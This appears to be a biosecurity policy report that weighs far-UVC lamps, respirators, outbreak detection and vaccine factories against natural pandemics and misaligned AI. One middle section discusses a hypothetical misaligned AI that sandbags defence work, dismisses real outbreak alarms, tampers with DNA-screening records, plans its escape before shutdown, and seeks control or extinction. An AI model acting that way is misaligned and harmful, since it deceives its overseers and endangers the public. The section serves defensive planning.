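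Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, tested far-UVC lamps in 12 Danish homes with 635 residents over one winter. One home had lamps in its common rooms, another had them in common rooms and bedrooms, and the other ten carried on as usual.

| Lamps | Residents | Hospital-treated infections per 10,000 resident-days | Rate compared with usual care, adjusted for age |
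|---|---|---|---|
| None | 470 | 86.2 | 1 |
| Common rooms | 76 | 10.4 | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.34) |
| Common rooms and bedrooms | 89 | 59.1 | 0.69 (0.23 to 2.07) |

The study reported an 88% fall in infections, but the home with more lamps did much worse than the home with fewer. There was only one home in each lamp group and no random allocation, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the lamps from other differences between the buildings and their staff. The home with the best result also cleaned its common rooms every day, which few of the others did. The count included urinary infections, many of which come from a resident's own bacteria. At least one author was affiliated with the company that made the lamps. The paper describes its results as preliminary.

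*Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a French trial with a much stronger design. The organisers installed 848 devices in 12 nursing homes and hid filters inside some of them to block the light. Nobody can tell from outside which devices work, and each home has one winter with working devices and one without. The second winter ended in April 2026. Until results of this quality are available, a budget holder should treat the 12% as the best estimate for lamps in shared rooms and the 88% as a reason to run a bigger trial.

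### Why partial coverage weakens a strong barrier

A lamp can destroy more than 98% of airborne virus, yet infections were only 12% lower in a trial. One likely reason is that people also catch diseases where there are no lamps. If a sixth of all infections happened in the common rooms and lamps stopped three quarters of those, the total would fall by about 12%.

If a barrier cuts transmission *f*-fold wherever it operates, and those places account for a share *c* of all transmission, total transmission falls by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*f*). For a fourfold barrier that covers half of transmission, the factor is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4), or 1.6. The table shows how little a stronger barrier helps if coverage stays the same.

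| Share of transmission covered | Fourfold barrier | 100-fold barrier | 10,000-fold barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 17 | 20 |

If barriers cover only half of transmission, they can at most halve the total. An outbreak can shrink only if the uncovered share is below 1/R. For a disease with an R of 3, even perfect barriers must cover more than two thirds of transmission.

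This target is demanding because most COVID-19 transmission happened in households, according to *Masking for COVID-19 and other respiratory viral infections*. If half of transmission takes place at home, perfectly clean air in every office, school and train would only reduce R from 3 to 1.5. A government would also have to clean the air in homes or help infected people to isolate.

Claims of very large combined reductions in transmission, such as one by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, usually come from multiplying the effects of several measures. Two barriers that each cut transmission fourfold where they apply will cut it 16-fold together only if both cover all of it. If both cover the same half, total transmission falls only 1.9-fold, but if each covers a different half, it falls fourfold. Someone who has already paid for clean air in offices should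 therefore turn to homes next, rather than add a second layer in offices.

The limit applies to the epidemic as a whole, but a good respirator can still save the person wearing it. The four pillars plan needs engineers and nurses to stay healthy at work even if the disease keeps spreading elsewhere, and thirty million respirators could keep them healthy without bringing R below 1.

### Which attacks barriers can stop

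A filter works the same wherever the virus came from, so for airborne diseases the value of barriers depends less on the source than the value of any measure assessed so far. Barriers have high value against natural outbreaks, lone misusers and organised groups. Their value against states is moderate to high, because a state could choose a disease that spreads some other way.

| Route of harm | Respirators | Cleaner indoor air |
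|---|---|---|
| Contagious disease that spreads through the air | High after an alarm | High indoors, even before an alarm |
| Non-contagious agent in the air, such as anthrax | Low without a warning | Low to moderate, and only indoors |
| Contaminated food or water | Close to nil | Close to nil |
| Insect bites | Close to nil | Close to nil |
| Disease of crops or livestock | Close to nil | Close to nil |

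People don't put on respirators until they hear about an outbreak, so a disease with a long silent phase could infect many of them first. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps work every day, even before anyone detects an outbreak, and they may also recover part of their cost by reducing ordinary flu. But fitting them in enough buildings takes years, whereas a government could stockpile respirators within months.

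### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. A mirror-image bacterium would be an artificial organism with the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and most of the scientists who once hoped to do so now argue against it.

Immune systems recognise molecules partly by their shape, so they might fail to detect such a bacterium. It could then infect people, animals and plants, and persist in soil and dust. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic at more than 10% but probably below 80%, and he stresses how uncertain the biology is.

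Barriers would be less effective against a pathogen carried in dust from outside than against an ordinary pandemic. When a disease spreads between people, the infected person's mask and the healthy person's mask each give 100-fold protection, which multiplies to 10,000-fold. Against dust, only the healthy person's mask helps, so protection is 100-fold. Snyder-Beattie thinks that might be enough, but people would also need clean places to take their masks off. He suggests blowing filtered air into buildings so that dirty air can't leak in through the cracks, as hospital clean rooms do. His ideas for improvising this with household materials work only in theory so far, and he says nobody is testing them full-time.

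Clean rooms wouldn't save crops or forests from mirror-image bacteria, and people can't live in them for ever. Physical barriers could at best give people some extra time, so the main defence is prevention, with scientists agreeing which steps towards creating the bacteria nobody should take.

### Signs that a barrier programme will fail

Even a large stockpile of respirators is useless without a plan to deliver it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Masks via Mail* proposes posting N95s to every American home through the system that delivered free COVID-19 tests. Officials can test such a plan by sending respirators to one town and counting how many people have one after 24 hours.

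National and state governments can also each leave the stock to the other. *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that the American national stockpile prioritises specialised medicines and that ASPR wants states to build up their own supplies. But the Federation of American Scientists found that many states had begun discarding their protective equipment as it expired. France does better. Its government says its reserve would last at least three months, according to Erkul Dayanc's *France says mask stock sufficient for 'at least 3 months'* (2026). French factories can make up to 3.5 billion masks a year, which is only about one a week for each resident.

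Poor fit is harder to notice than a shortage of respirators. At least 10% to 15% of health workers can't get a good fit from the N95s available to them, according to *CSO (Canadian Society of Otolaryngology)*. *Elastomeric respirators are safer and more sustainable alternatives to disposable N95 masks* cites a study in which nearly half of the health professionals who had passed a fit test failed it three months later. Elastomeric models seal more easily, but not over a beard. A buyer should test fit on a sample of the workforce and order several sizes, plus some powered hoods for people whom no mask fits.

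Workers who never use their respirators in ordinary times will have to learn how during an emergency. Many health workers dislike elastomeric models, which muffle speech and look alarming. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using them during flu outbreaks and wildfire smoke. Regulation makes this harder, because an American employer who issues a respirator normally has to run a full protection programme, often with medical checks. The regulator has relaxed these rules in past pandemics, and the Federation wants it to announce in advance when it would do so again.

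Standards are the last thing to check, since a buyer can't enforce a promise of "clean air" that doesn't include a number. A summer agenda from the National Academies (2026) lists an American standard for general-public respirators as still in progress. For buildings, the engineering society ASHRAE published a standard on infectious aerosols in 2023, but it is binding only if a government or a contract adopts it. A grant for cleaner air in schools should therefore specify how much clean air each classroom must have per pupil, and pay for measurements after installation.

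## Checking which defences still help against a misaligned AI

A respirator blocks a virus no matter who released it, but someone has to make, store and deliver the respirator. If a human attacks, people and companies who want to survive will do those jobs, but a misaligned AI that attacks may already be running the factory or the delivery network. This makes misaligned AI the hardest case for all-purpose biosecurity, and some people who study AI risk doubt that such defences would make much difference.

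### The case that an AI's attack could fail

Much of the public argument concerns *AI 2027*, the fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, a misaligned AI that already controls most of the world releases biological weapons in 2030. The weapons kill almost everyone, and drones then kill the survivors.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI in the AI 2027 scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If technology moves that fast, he argues, people could protect themselves with far better tools than they have now.

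Buterin multiplies three effects. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light might cut transmission fourfold. Near-instant tests that let infected people isolate might cut it threefold. Boosting the airways' general defences might add a factor of 1.5. The product is 18, and he puts the total at "perhaps 10-20x". He thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

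The claim about measles is optimistic. Estimates of its R usually run from 12 to 18, so an 18-fold cut would only just be enough, and a tenfold cut would not. The calculation also assumes that the measures reach everyone. If better air covered half of all transmission, and fast tests reached half of infected people, the fourfold and threefold cuts would shrink to 1.6-fold and 1.5-fold. The total reduction would then be 3.6-fold, enough to stop a disease with an R of 3 but not one with an R of 4. Buterin accepts that many of his measures look unrealistic on a short timescale, but he argues that a world able to build the AI in the story could also build them.

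His argument doesn't require perfect defences, either. An AI in a powerful position has a lot to lose, so he expects that a high chance of even partial failure would deter it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI values total control at 100, its present position at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 60%. But if its developers are about to shut it down, its present position may be worth only 5, and then a 6% chance is enough. Deterrence is therefore weakest just after people discover that the AI is misaligned. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines an AI in this position, which plans its escape because it expects its developers to catch it.

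Buterin sets three conditions for his defences to succeed:

- Local authorities run physical security, including protection against disease and drones, and the leading AI does not control them all.
- The leading AI cannot hack every country's or city's defences at once.
- The leading AI does not control information so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defence.

He thinks local control could go either way, depending on what governments choose over the next few years. He is more hopeful about hacking than most security experts, because developers with good AI tools could find the bugs in their own software before releasing it. To counter manipulation, he wants people to have AI assistants that are loyal to them.

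Buterin admits that his arguments about disease don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life, such as mirror-image bacteria. He expects neither would give an AI the sudden, clean victory in the story. Mirror life is probably at least ten years away, according to *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, a summary of an interview with Moulange, but some leading biologists fear that AI could bring it sooner.

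### Who would build the defences

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a reply posted on the online forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo (2025) expects the leading AI companies to absorb or crush their rivals by 2028. Those companies' AIs would then develop the filters, tests and vaccines, and could sabotage anything that threatened the AIs' plans. Buterin's loyal assistants would not help, since in the AI 2027 story nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

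Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, replied that an AI which deliberately underperforms, or "sandbags", risks getting caught. The company's employees could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI left out, the employees would have some evidence that it was sandbagging, and could train it to stop.

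Kokotajlo was not persuaded. He said the AI could run many impressive defence projects and neglect only those that would stop it, and people would never agree that the gaps were suspicious. Similarly, an AI in *AI 2027* does most of its safety research properly and holds back only on the small part that might expose it. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought that pressuring the AI would have a substantial effect if the whole company supported doing so. Kokotajlo granted this, but he expects the company's leaders to trust their AI.

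Davidson thought it unlikely that a company would go to so much trouble, so his reply shows that sabotage would be risky for the AI but gives little reason to expect that anyone would catch it. It is safer to build defences before AI systems take over the work, because an AI that doesn't exist yet cannot tamper with respirators as they are made and stockpiled. Kokotajlo agrees that defenders have a better chance if superhuman AI takes longer to arrive.

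Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could kill everyone, doubts that people will prepare in time. In the same discussion, before reading Buterin's essay, he asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He added that even COVID-19 did not lead governments to shut down risky virus research, let alone invest massively in defence. Buterin's essay argues that an economy able to cover fields with factories by 2030 could also put lamps and filters in its buildings. This is only a partial answer to Yudkowsky, because being able to prepare does not mean that people will.

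The prediction that nobody will buy a defence is a poor reason for an official to refuse to buy it. That prediction matters more for measures that need wide coverage. A hospital that stores respirators protects its own staff whatever its neighbours do, but clean air in one office block hardly slows an epidemic.

Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, argued in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post that a misaligned superintelligence would probably choose a better method of killing people than any we can think of, so blocking the method in the story may achieve little. Kokotajlo accepts that careful preparation could defeat any particular method, but only if a rival company with a trustworthy AI prepared quickly enough.

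Demski's objection is more serious when the AI's next-best option is almost as likely to succeed as a pathogen. Suppose a very powerful AI has a 95% chance of success with a pathogen and a 90% chance with something else. A perfect biological defence would lower its chances by only five percentage points. A weaker AI might have a 20% chance with a pathogen and a 4% chance otherwise. The same defence would then lower its chances by 16 points, removing most of the danger.

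### RAND's study of extinction

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes a 2025 study he led that tried to find any way AI could conclusively threaten humanity with extinction. His team looked at nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and asked whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try.

The team concluded that a nuclear war started by AI would probably leave survivors, but that a pandemic was a plausible extinction threat. Killing everyone would still be very hard. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The AI's main obstacle would be reaching the communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening.

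The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's cautious verdict on pandemics: the researchers could not determine whether they were a likely extinction risk, but "cannot rule out the possibility". They also found that an AI would need four things for any of their extinction scenarios:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the necessary physical systems
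- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

At present the last of these would be very difficult. If enough people died, the infrastructure that AI depends on would almost certainly shut down.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the study had set too strict a test, because an AI could take control without first killing everyone, then take as long as it liked to kill the survivors. The essay notes that the Netherlands, with 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150, or roughly 0.01% of the population.

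This is a fair criticism, and it affects what a government should buy. A few remote and well-supplied communities are very valuable if the aim is to prevent extinction. They would do little to prevent a takeover, because that depends on whether governments, power stations and armies keep working. Respirators for essential workers and clean air in control rooms would help more with that. Kokotajlo points out that even a country whose defences held against the first attack would still have to withstand the AI's army of robots and drones.

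### Whether the AI still needs people

An early, limited AI may know more biology than any scientist but still need people to receive parcels, handle materials and keep its data centre running. Each helper might refuse, make a mistake or call the police, which is why many defences against human attackers also work against this AI. It is also a nearer danger than an AI that needs no human help. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

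A far superior AI would have its own robots, factories and laboratories, so it could do without human helpers. This independence matters more here than intelligence, and it could arrive suddenly. According to another RAND paper, millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

How long the limited stage lasts depends on how fast the leader pulls away. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that if all AIs grow exponentially, a leader twice as powerful as its rivals stays twice as powerful. If the growth rate rises, the gap widens, and after a single large breakthrough the leader might take over everything. In the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo thought defenders six months behind would probably lose, but Davidson thought six months might not matter much, because building infrastructure and taking over the world would take years.

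Having several strong companies would not guarantee that any of them had a trustworthy AI. In the AI Futures Project scenario, three American companies start 2027 within about a month of each other in AI development, but the leader then pulls further ahead, and its misaligned AI allies with a Chinese company's AI. Finnveden warned that misaligned AIs might join forces and divide the spoils. Davidson answered that any of them could betray the others in return for a deal with humans, who could offer legal guarantees.

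### Testing each defence

Before buying a defence, an official can ask whether it runs on networked software, which an AI might hack, and whether AI systems would have to produce it during the crisis. The official should also ask whether the defence depends on surprise, because an attacker who has studied it can then plan around it, and whether it would work if it were already installed when the attack came.

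| Defence | Networked software | AI-run production | Dependence on surprise | Works if already installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | High | Low | Moderate | Yes, while the AI has to buy DNA |
| Outbreak detection | High | Low | Low if it reads all genetic material | Yes, if people can check the results |
| Stockpiled medicines | Low | Low | High | Only against the agents they treat |
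| Vaccine platforms | High | Possibly high | Low to moderate | No, because the vaccine doesn't exist yet |
| Stored respirators | Low, except for delivery | Low | Moderate | Yes, once people have them |
| Filters and germicidal lamps | Low if unconnected | Low | Moderate | Yes |

A limited AI that orders DNA through a human buyer faces the same screening as the buyer would alone. But screening runs on computers, and an AI that broke into them might alter an order or a customer's record. Suppliers could make this harder by keeping an offline copy of their records and having an employee confirm sensitive orders with the customer's institution through a separate channel. Neither screening nor these precautions would stop an AI that made its own DNA.

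Outbreak detection is also vulnerable. SecureBio already uses AI to dismiss most of the false alarms from its sewage sequencing, and a misaligned AI in that job could dismiss a real warning. It would help if people rechecked even a small random sample of what the AI dismisses. If they recheck 5%, they have a 64% chance of seeing at least one real warning if the AI has dismissed 20, and a 95% chance if it has dismissed 60. Freezing the original samples would let another laboratory repeat the work with different software. Doctors would also notice patients falling ill, though perhaps too late.

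Detection is especially useful against the attack in *AI 2027*, which succeeds only because nobody notices the infections. Buterin doubts that a silently spreading weapon could reach the whole world if many places were sequencing continuously. But a far superior AI might control the laboratories, or attack too fast for an alarm to help.

Medicines lose more of their value. A stockpile needs almost no software once it is in the warehouse, but an AI, like a hostile state, can choose an agent that the stockpile doesn't treat. Vaccine platforms can adapt to a new agent, but even the 100-day target leaves a long wait, during which the AI could release something else. If AI systems design the vaccine, analyse the trials and run the factory, they could delay the vaccine or make it worse at any of those stages. A production line that people know how to run by hand would give some protection, but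 it would be less efficient in ordinary times.

Physical barriers hold up best against a misaligned AI. A stored respirator has no software, and nobody has to make it during the crisis. Delivery is the weak point, so local stores are better than one national warehouse that depends on a computerised network. Filters and lamps are similarly robust if they have an ordinary wall switch. Connecting them to a building's control system may save energy, but it gives an AI a way to turn them off.

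An AI could respond to barriers by choosing a route they don't cover, such as food, or by using weapons that don't cause disease. It might also choose a pathogen that outlasts them by multiplying and persisting in the environment, a severe scenario that RAND has described. Respirators would then delay the harm but not prevent it.

### How much of the value carries over

The table estimates how much of each measure's value against a small group of human attackers would remain against an AI. The figures are judgements and assume that buyers take the cheap precautions above, such as keeping records and equipment offline.

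| Defence | Limited AI that needs people | Far superior AI |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | 60–90% | 0–5% |
| Outbreak detection | 50–80% | 5–20% |
| Medicines | 40–70% | 0–10% |
| Physical barriers | 70–95% | 5–30% |

These percentages don't measure how likely an AI is to attack. Published guesses about the chance of an AI catastrophe run as high as 99.99%. AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is making "a wild guess", according to Axios.

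If the four measures count equally, the midpoints average about 70% for the limited AI and 10% for the far superior one. An official who thinks four in five AI attacks would come from a limited AI should therefore expect the package to keep about 58% of its value. If the official thinks the share is only one in five, that figure falls to about 22%. Using the ends of the ranges instead of the midpoints gives estimates from 13% to 70%.

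## Counting the benefit against natural pandemics

The no-regret claim depends heavily on how much good the same money would do against flu, coronaviruses and other natural pathogens. Even an official who doubts that an AI will ever attack anyone can weigh that benefit.

### Why rare pandemics dominate the average

Expected annual loss is the chance of a pandemic in a given year multiplied by the damage it would do, added up over pandemics of every size. Suppose a mild pandemic has a 10% chance of starting each year and kills 100,000 people, while a severe one has a 1% chance and kills 50 million. The mild one then kills an average of 10,000 people a year and the severe one 500,000, so the severe pandemic accounts for nearly all of the expected deaths even though it is a tenth as likely.

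Real epidemics follow a similar pattern. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) assembled records of 476 epidemics since 1600 and measured their intensity, meaning deaths per thousand people in the world per year. They compared severe epidemics with mild ones using only the 395 from before the end of 1945, because later vaccines and treatments cut many epidemics short. They found that the chance of exceeding a given intensity is roughly proportional to that intensity to the power of −0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is about a fifth as likely. Ten times the deaths at a fifth of the frequency gives twice the expected deaths, so each tenfold step up in intensity adds about twice as much to the average as the step below it.

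Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, reached the same conclusion by simulation, a method insurers also use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Their model starts outbreaks of flu, coronaviruses and haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, then spreads them through the world's population, allowing for travel and for how well prepared each place is. They simulated the next year 100,000 times. On average, respiratory pandemics killed 2.5 million people per simulated year, and haemorrhagic fevers killed another 26,000.

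Hardly any year was close to that average. In nine years out of ten, no respiratory outbreak killed more than about 1,400 people. Only 1.4% of the simulated respiratory outbreaks killed more than 50 million, but they caused 68% of the deaths.

Madhav and colleagues left out bioterrorism and laboratory accidents, so an official preparing a budget can add a separate estimate for attacks without counting any death twice. They also left out bacteria, insect-borne diseases and pathogens unknown to science, so they regard their total as a lower bound.

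### The chance of another COVID-19

Marani and colleagues found that the mix of mild and severe epidemics had stayed stable for centuries, while the number of epidemics per year had varied ninefold. They therefore took the mix from the long record and the yearly number from 2000 to 2019. They estimated that a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 occurs once in 59 years on average, and one as intense as the 1918 flu once in 400. The journal later published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) followed the corrected work and estimated that a COVID-scale pandemic occurs once in 105 years.

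Other forecasters expect one sooner. Metabiota, a company that tracks disease risks, gave a 47% to 57% chance within 25 years, according to Devex. Ginkgo Biosecurity, whose simulations Madhav and colleagues use, has published a yearly chance of 2.5% to 3.3%, which is equivalent to Metabiota's estimate. The newer chapter by Madhav and colleagues lowers this range slightly. Fortune's *Disease forecasters are convinced there's a 27% chance of another COVID-like pandemic* (2023) reports that another company, Airfinity, put the chance at 27.5% by 2033.

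| Estimate | Chance per year | Chance within 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Glennerster and colleagues, from the corrected data | 1% | 21% |
| Marani and colleagues, before the correction | 1.7% | 35% |
| Madhav and colleagues | 2–3% | 40–53% |
| Metabiota | 2.5–3.3% | 47–57% |
| Airfinity | 3.2% | 55% |

These conversions between yearly and longer-term chances assume that the risk stays constant. Marani and colleagues warn that it could triple within decades as people disturb more animal habitats, though better vaccines would reduce the death toll.

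The forecasters also define "COVID-scale" differently. Marani and colleagues compare deaths per year, while Madhav and colleagues compare total deaths. Madhav and colleagues mention the 6.5 million deaths that countries had reported by the end of 2022, but their results give a 4.5% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills more than 8 million people. Their estimate of 2% to 3% for a COVID-scale pandemic fits one that kills roughly 20 to 35 million. That range includes the 27 million excess deaths that *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, attributes to COVID-19.

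An official could reasonably plan on a 1% to 3% chance of another such pandemic each year. Even at 3%, there is a 74% chance of none in ten years, so a good programme will probably look wasteful to whoever reviews it after a decade.

### What pandemics cost

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan converted the corrected frequencies into a monetary loss by adding up the value of deaths, lost economic output and lost schooling. They valued each death at $1.3 million, a worldwide estimate based on how people trade money against small risks of dying. They estimated lost output by fitting a line through five past outbreaks (the 1918 flu, SARS, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19), and assumed that the ratio of lost schooling to lost output would be the same as in COVID-19.

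The total is $712 billion a year, made up of $519 billion for deaths, $112 billion for output and $81 billion for learning. *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2022), which was presented to European officials, gave an earlier estimate of $800 billion. The more recent chapter on vaccines, in the same World Bank volume as the simulations by Madhav and colleagues, puts the total at about $700 billion.

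The two chapters' estimates differ by about a factor of ten. The $519 billion allows for future growth in incomes. Without that growth it is about $311 billion, which at $1.3 million per death implies about 240,000 deaths a year, compared with 2.5 million in the simulations. At the same value per death, 2.5 million deaths would cost about $3.3 trillion a year.

Part of the gap comes from a deliberately cautious assumption by Glennerster and her co-authors that no pandemic could be more intense than the highest estimate for the 1918 flu, equivalent to about 140 million deaths a year in today's population. Removing that cap multiplies the cost of deaths by about 2.5, so the cap can't account for the whole tenfold difference. The rest presumably comes from different estimates of how often severe pandemics occur, and a few centuries of records aren't enough to settle that.

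### The break-even calculation

A programme that costs $10 billion a year pays for itself if it cuts expected losses of $712 billion by 1.4% (10 divided by 712). The table shows the same calculation for other loss estimates.

| What the official counts | Expected loss per year | Cut needed to justify $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lost economic output only | $112 billion | 8.9% |
| All losses, with pandemics half as likely | $356 billion | 2.8% |
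| All losses, main estimate | $712 billion | 1.4% |
| All losses, with no cap on severity short of extinction | $1.5 trillion | 0.7% |
| All losses, discounting the future at 2% a year instead of 4% | $2.1 trillion | 0.5% |
| Deaths only, from the simulations | $3.3 trillion | 0.3% |

The estimates differ about thirtyfold, but a finance ministry that refuses to put a monetary value on lives raises the hurdle more than any dispute about how often pandemics occur does. The value of lives makes up nearly three quarters of the main estimate and never appears in a treasury's accounts.

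These losses are also worldwide, whereas most budgets are national. Madhav and colleagues expect an average of 71,000 American deaths a year. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan cite an American figure of $7.2 million per death, which would put the annual loss at about $510 billion. A $10 billion national programme would then have to prevent about 2% of those deaths to justify its cost. If pandemic deaths are ten times rarer, as the lower estimate implies, it would have to prevent about 20%. The choice between the estimates therefore matters much more to an American official than to someone running a global fund.

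To clear even the low hurdle of preventing 1.4% of respiratory deaths, a programme has to work in a severe pandemic, when hospitals are full and staff are ill. In the simulations, outbreaks that kill fewer than 8 million people account for only 3% of respiratory deaths, so a programme that helped only in those outbreaks would have to prevent nearly half of the deaths in them. An outbreak that would have killed 50 million people counts as a large one even if the programme stops it early.

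Spare vaccine factories probably meet that test. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan estimated that a global programme would cost $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year, or about $7.4 billion a year if the initial sum is spread out at 4% interest. Together with capacity added during the pandemic, it would be enough to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months. They expect the programme's benefits to exceed its costs by more than $500 billion, about 6% of the $8.4 trillion expected loss from the next serious pandemic.

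The comparison is demanding because the alternative is a world that builds factories in a hurry once the pandemic starts. It also allows for vaccines that fail and people who refuse them. But the result depends on the judgement that limited factory capacity was the main cause of delay in COVID-19, when making enough doses for 70% of the world took about two years. If nobody could find a vaccine for a pandemic, the factories would go unused.

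Such a programme would be worthwhile even without a treaty. By the same model, the United States would gain $61 billion from running one alone, and Brazil would gain $15 billion.

### What each measure is worth if only nature attacks

The ratings below are judgements about how much of a measure's value would remain if nobody ever used a biological weapon.

| Measure | Value left in a natural pandemic | Value in a year without one |
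|---|---|---|
| Vaccine platforms, factories and trial networks | Most | Some, if they also work on ordinary diseases |
| Outbreak detection | Most | Some, from finding measles, polio and food poisoning |
| Clean indoor air | Most, if the disease is airborne | Some every winter |
| Stored respirators | Most, if the disease is airborne | Little |
| Medicines for anthrax or smallpox | Little | Almost none |
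| DNA screening and limits on AI models | Almost none | Almost none |

Clean air is unusual among biosecurity measures because it can save money even without a pandemic. Suppose a care home has 100 respiratory infections a year, each costing $500 in treatment and staff time. If germicidal lamps prevent 12% of them, the best trial estimate so far, they save $6,000 a year. That would more than cover lamps that cost $4,000 a year to own and run, even if no pandemic ever came. If the lamps cost $10,000 a year, their benefit in pandemics would have to justify the other $4,000. The infection costs are invented, but an owner could replace them with real ones from a single winter.

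DNA screening may still be an excellent purchase, but an official can't use the $712 billion to defend it.

### What AI adds to the case

If flu and coronaviruses already justify the spending, the risk from AI doesn't change whether to spend, but it can still affect how much to spend and how soon.

Expert forecasts give a rough idea of how much AI might add. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, AI that matched top virologists raised the median expert's yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic by 1.2 percentage points, to 1.5%. If each such epidemic killed 100,000 people, the survey's threshold, AI would add 1,200 expected deaths a year, worth about $1.6 billion, or 0.2% of the $712 billion. At 20 million deaths per epidemic, AI would add 240,000 expected deaths a year, worth about $310 billion and equal to the lower estimate of the natural toll. AI's effect on the budget therefore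 depends mostly on how large an attack could get, which the survey did not cover.

This example uses the larger figure and assumes that each extra $10 billion a year buys less protection than the one before. The percentages are invented.

| Spending per year | Further cut in expected losses | Saving from nature alone | Saving with AI included |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $10 billion | 3% | $21 billion | $31 billion |
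| Second $10 billion | 1.6% | $11 billion | $16 billion |
| Third $10 billion | 1.2% | $9 billion | $12 billion |
| Fourth $10 billion | 0.8% | $6 billion | $8 billion |

The risk of natural pandemics alone justifies spending $20 billion a year on biosecurity, and the risk from AI raises that to $30 billion. Delaying the first $10 billion by a year loses a net $11 billion without the AI risk and $21 billion with it. Someone arguing for biosecurity because of AI can honestly count only these differences, plus the benefit of measures such as DNA screening that natural pandemics wouldn't justify at all.

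Governments don't buy every defence that the risk of natural pandemics would justify. Madhav and colleagues describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which funding rises after a crisis and soon falls again. The Center for Global Development blames this partly on the mistaken belief that COVID-19 was a once-in-a-century event. If a donor who worries about AI pays for something the health ministry has neglected, the donation produces the full benefit, most of which is protection from ordinary viruses. If the ministry would have paid anyway, the donation only saves the ministry money.

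### Defences built for the wrong disease

Money raised by warning about extreme engineered agents may go to defences that are not needed in ordinary outbreaks. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States spent heavily on research and medicines for a short list of potential weapons. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists complained in an open letter to the head of the National Institutes of Health that the new priorities were drawing research away from microbes that make far more people ill. The agency replied that the biodefence money was additional.

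Some of that spending did help against a natural disease. The government had paid to develop a newer smallpox vaccine, and in 2022 health workers gave it to people at risk of mpox, a disease caused by a related virus. But this was luck, and planners can't count on the next outbreak resembling something on the weapons list.

A planner can test a proposed purchase by asking what it would have done in the five outbreaks Glennerster, Snyder and Tan used. Cleaner air would have helped against the 1918 flu and COVID-19, but hardly at all against Ebola, which spreads through direct contact, or Zika, which mosquitoes carry. Vaccines for smallpox and anthrax would have helped in none of the five. They may still be worth buying, but the estimated risk of an attack has to justify their whole cost.

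## Counting costs and unintended harms

Suppose a defence costs $100 million a year and has a net annual benefit of $10 million if the threat is a misaligned AI, because it reduces losses from natural outbreaks. Suppose also that the laboratory behind it has a 0.1% chance each year of leaking a pathogen, and that a leak would cost $15 billion. The expected harm is $15 million a year, so the defence has a net loss of $5 million a year and is no longer a no-regret investment. Such harms are easy to leave out of a budget because they are rare and usually fall on someone else.

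The harms fall into five groups: wasted money, injury to the people a measure is meant to protect, leaks of dangerous material or knowledge, suspicion among rival states, and loss of liberty or access.

### Money

For most of the decade before COVID-19, the American national stockpile spent nearly half its budget of about $500 million a year on anthrax vaccine from one company, Emergent BioSolutions, as Chris Hamby and Sheryl Gay Stolberg reported in the *New York Times* in 2021. The stockpile had handed out most of its N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. At the Federation of American Scientists' prices, $250 million would have bought 6 to 12 million reusable respirators each year, enough to give one to all 50 million essential workers within four to eight years.

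The vaccine may have been worth buying. If preventing an American death is worth $7.2 million, the vaccine would justify its cost by preventing an average of about 35 deaths a year, or 3,500 in one large attack per century. But the last few million doses protect far fewer people than the first few million, and antibiotics also treat anthrax. The stockpile's managers should have compared the benefits of the last $50 million spent on vaccine with those of the first $50 million spent on masks.

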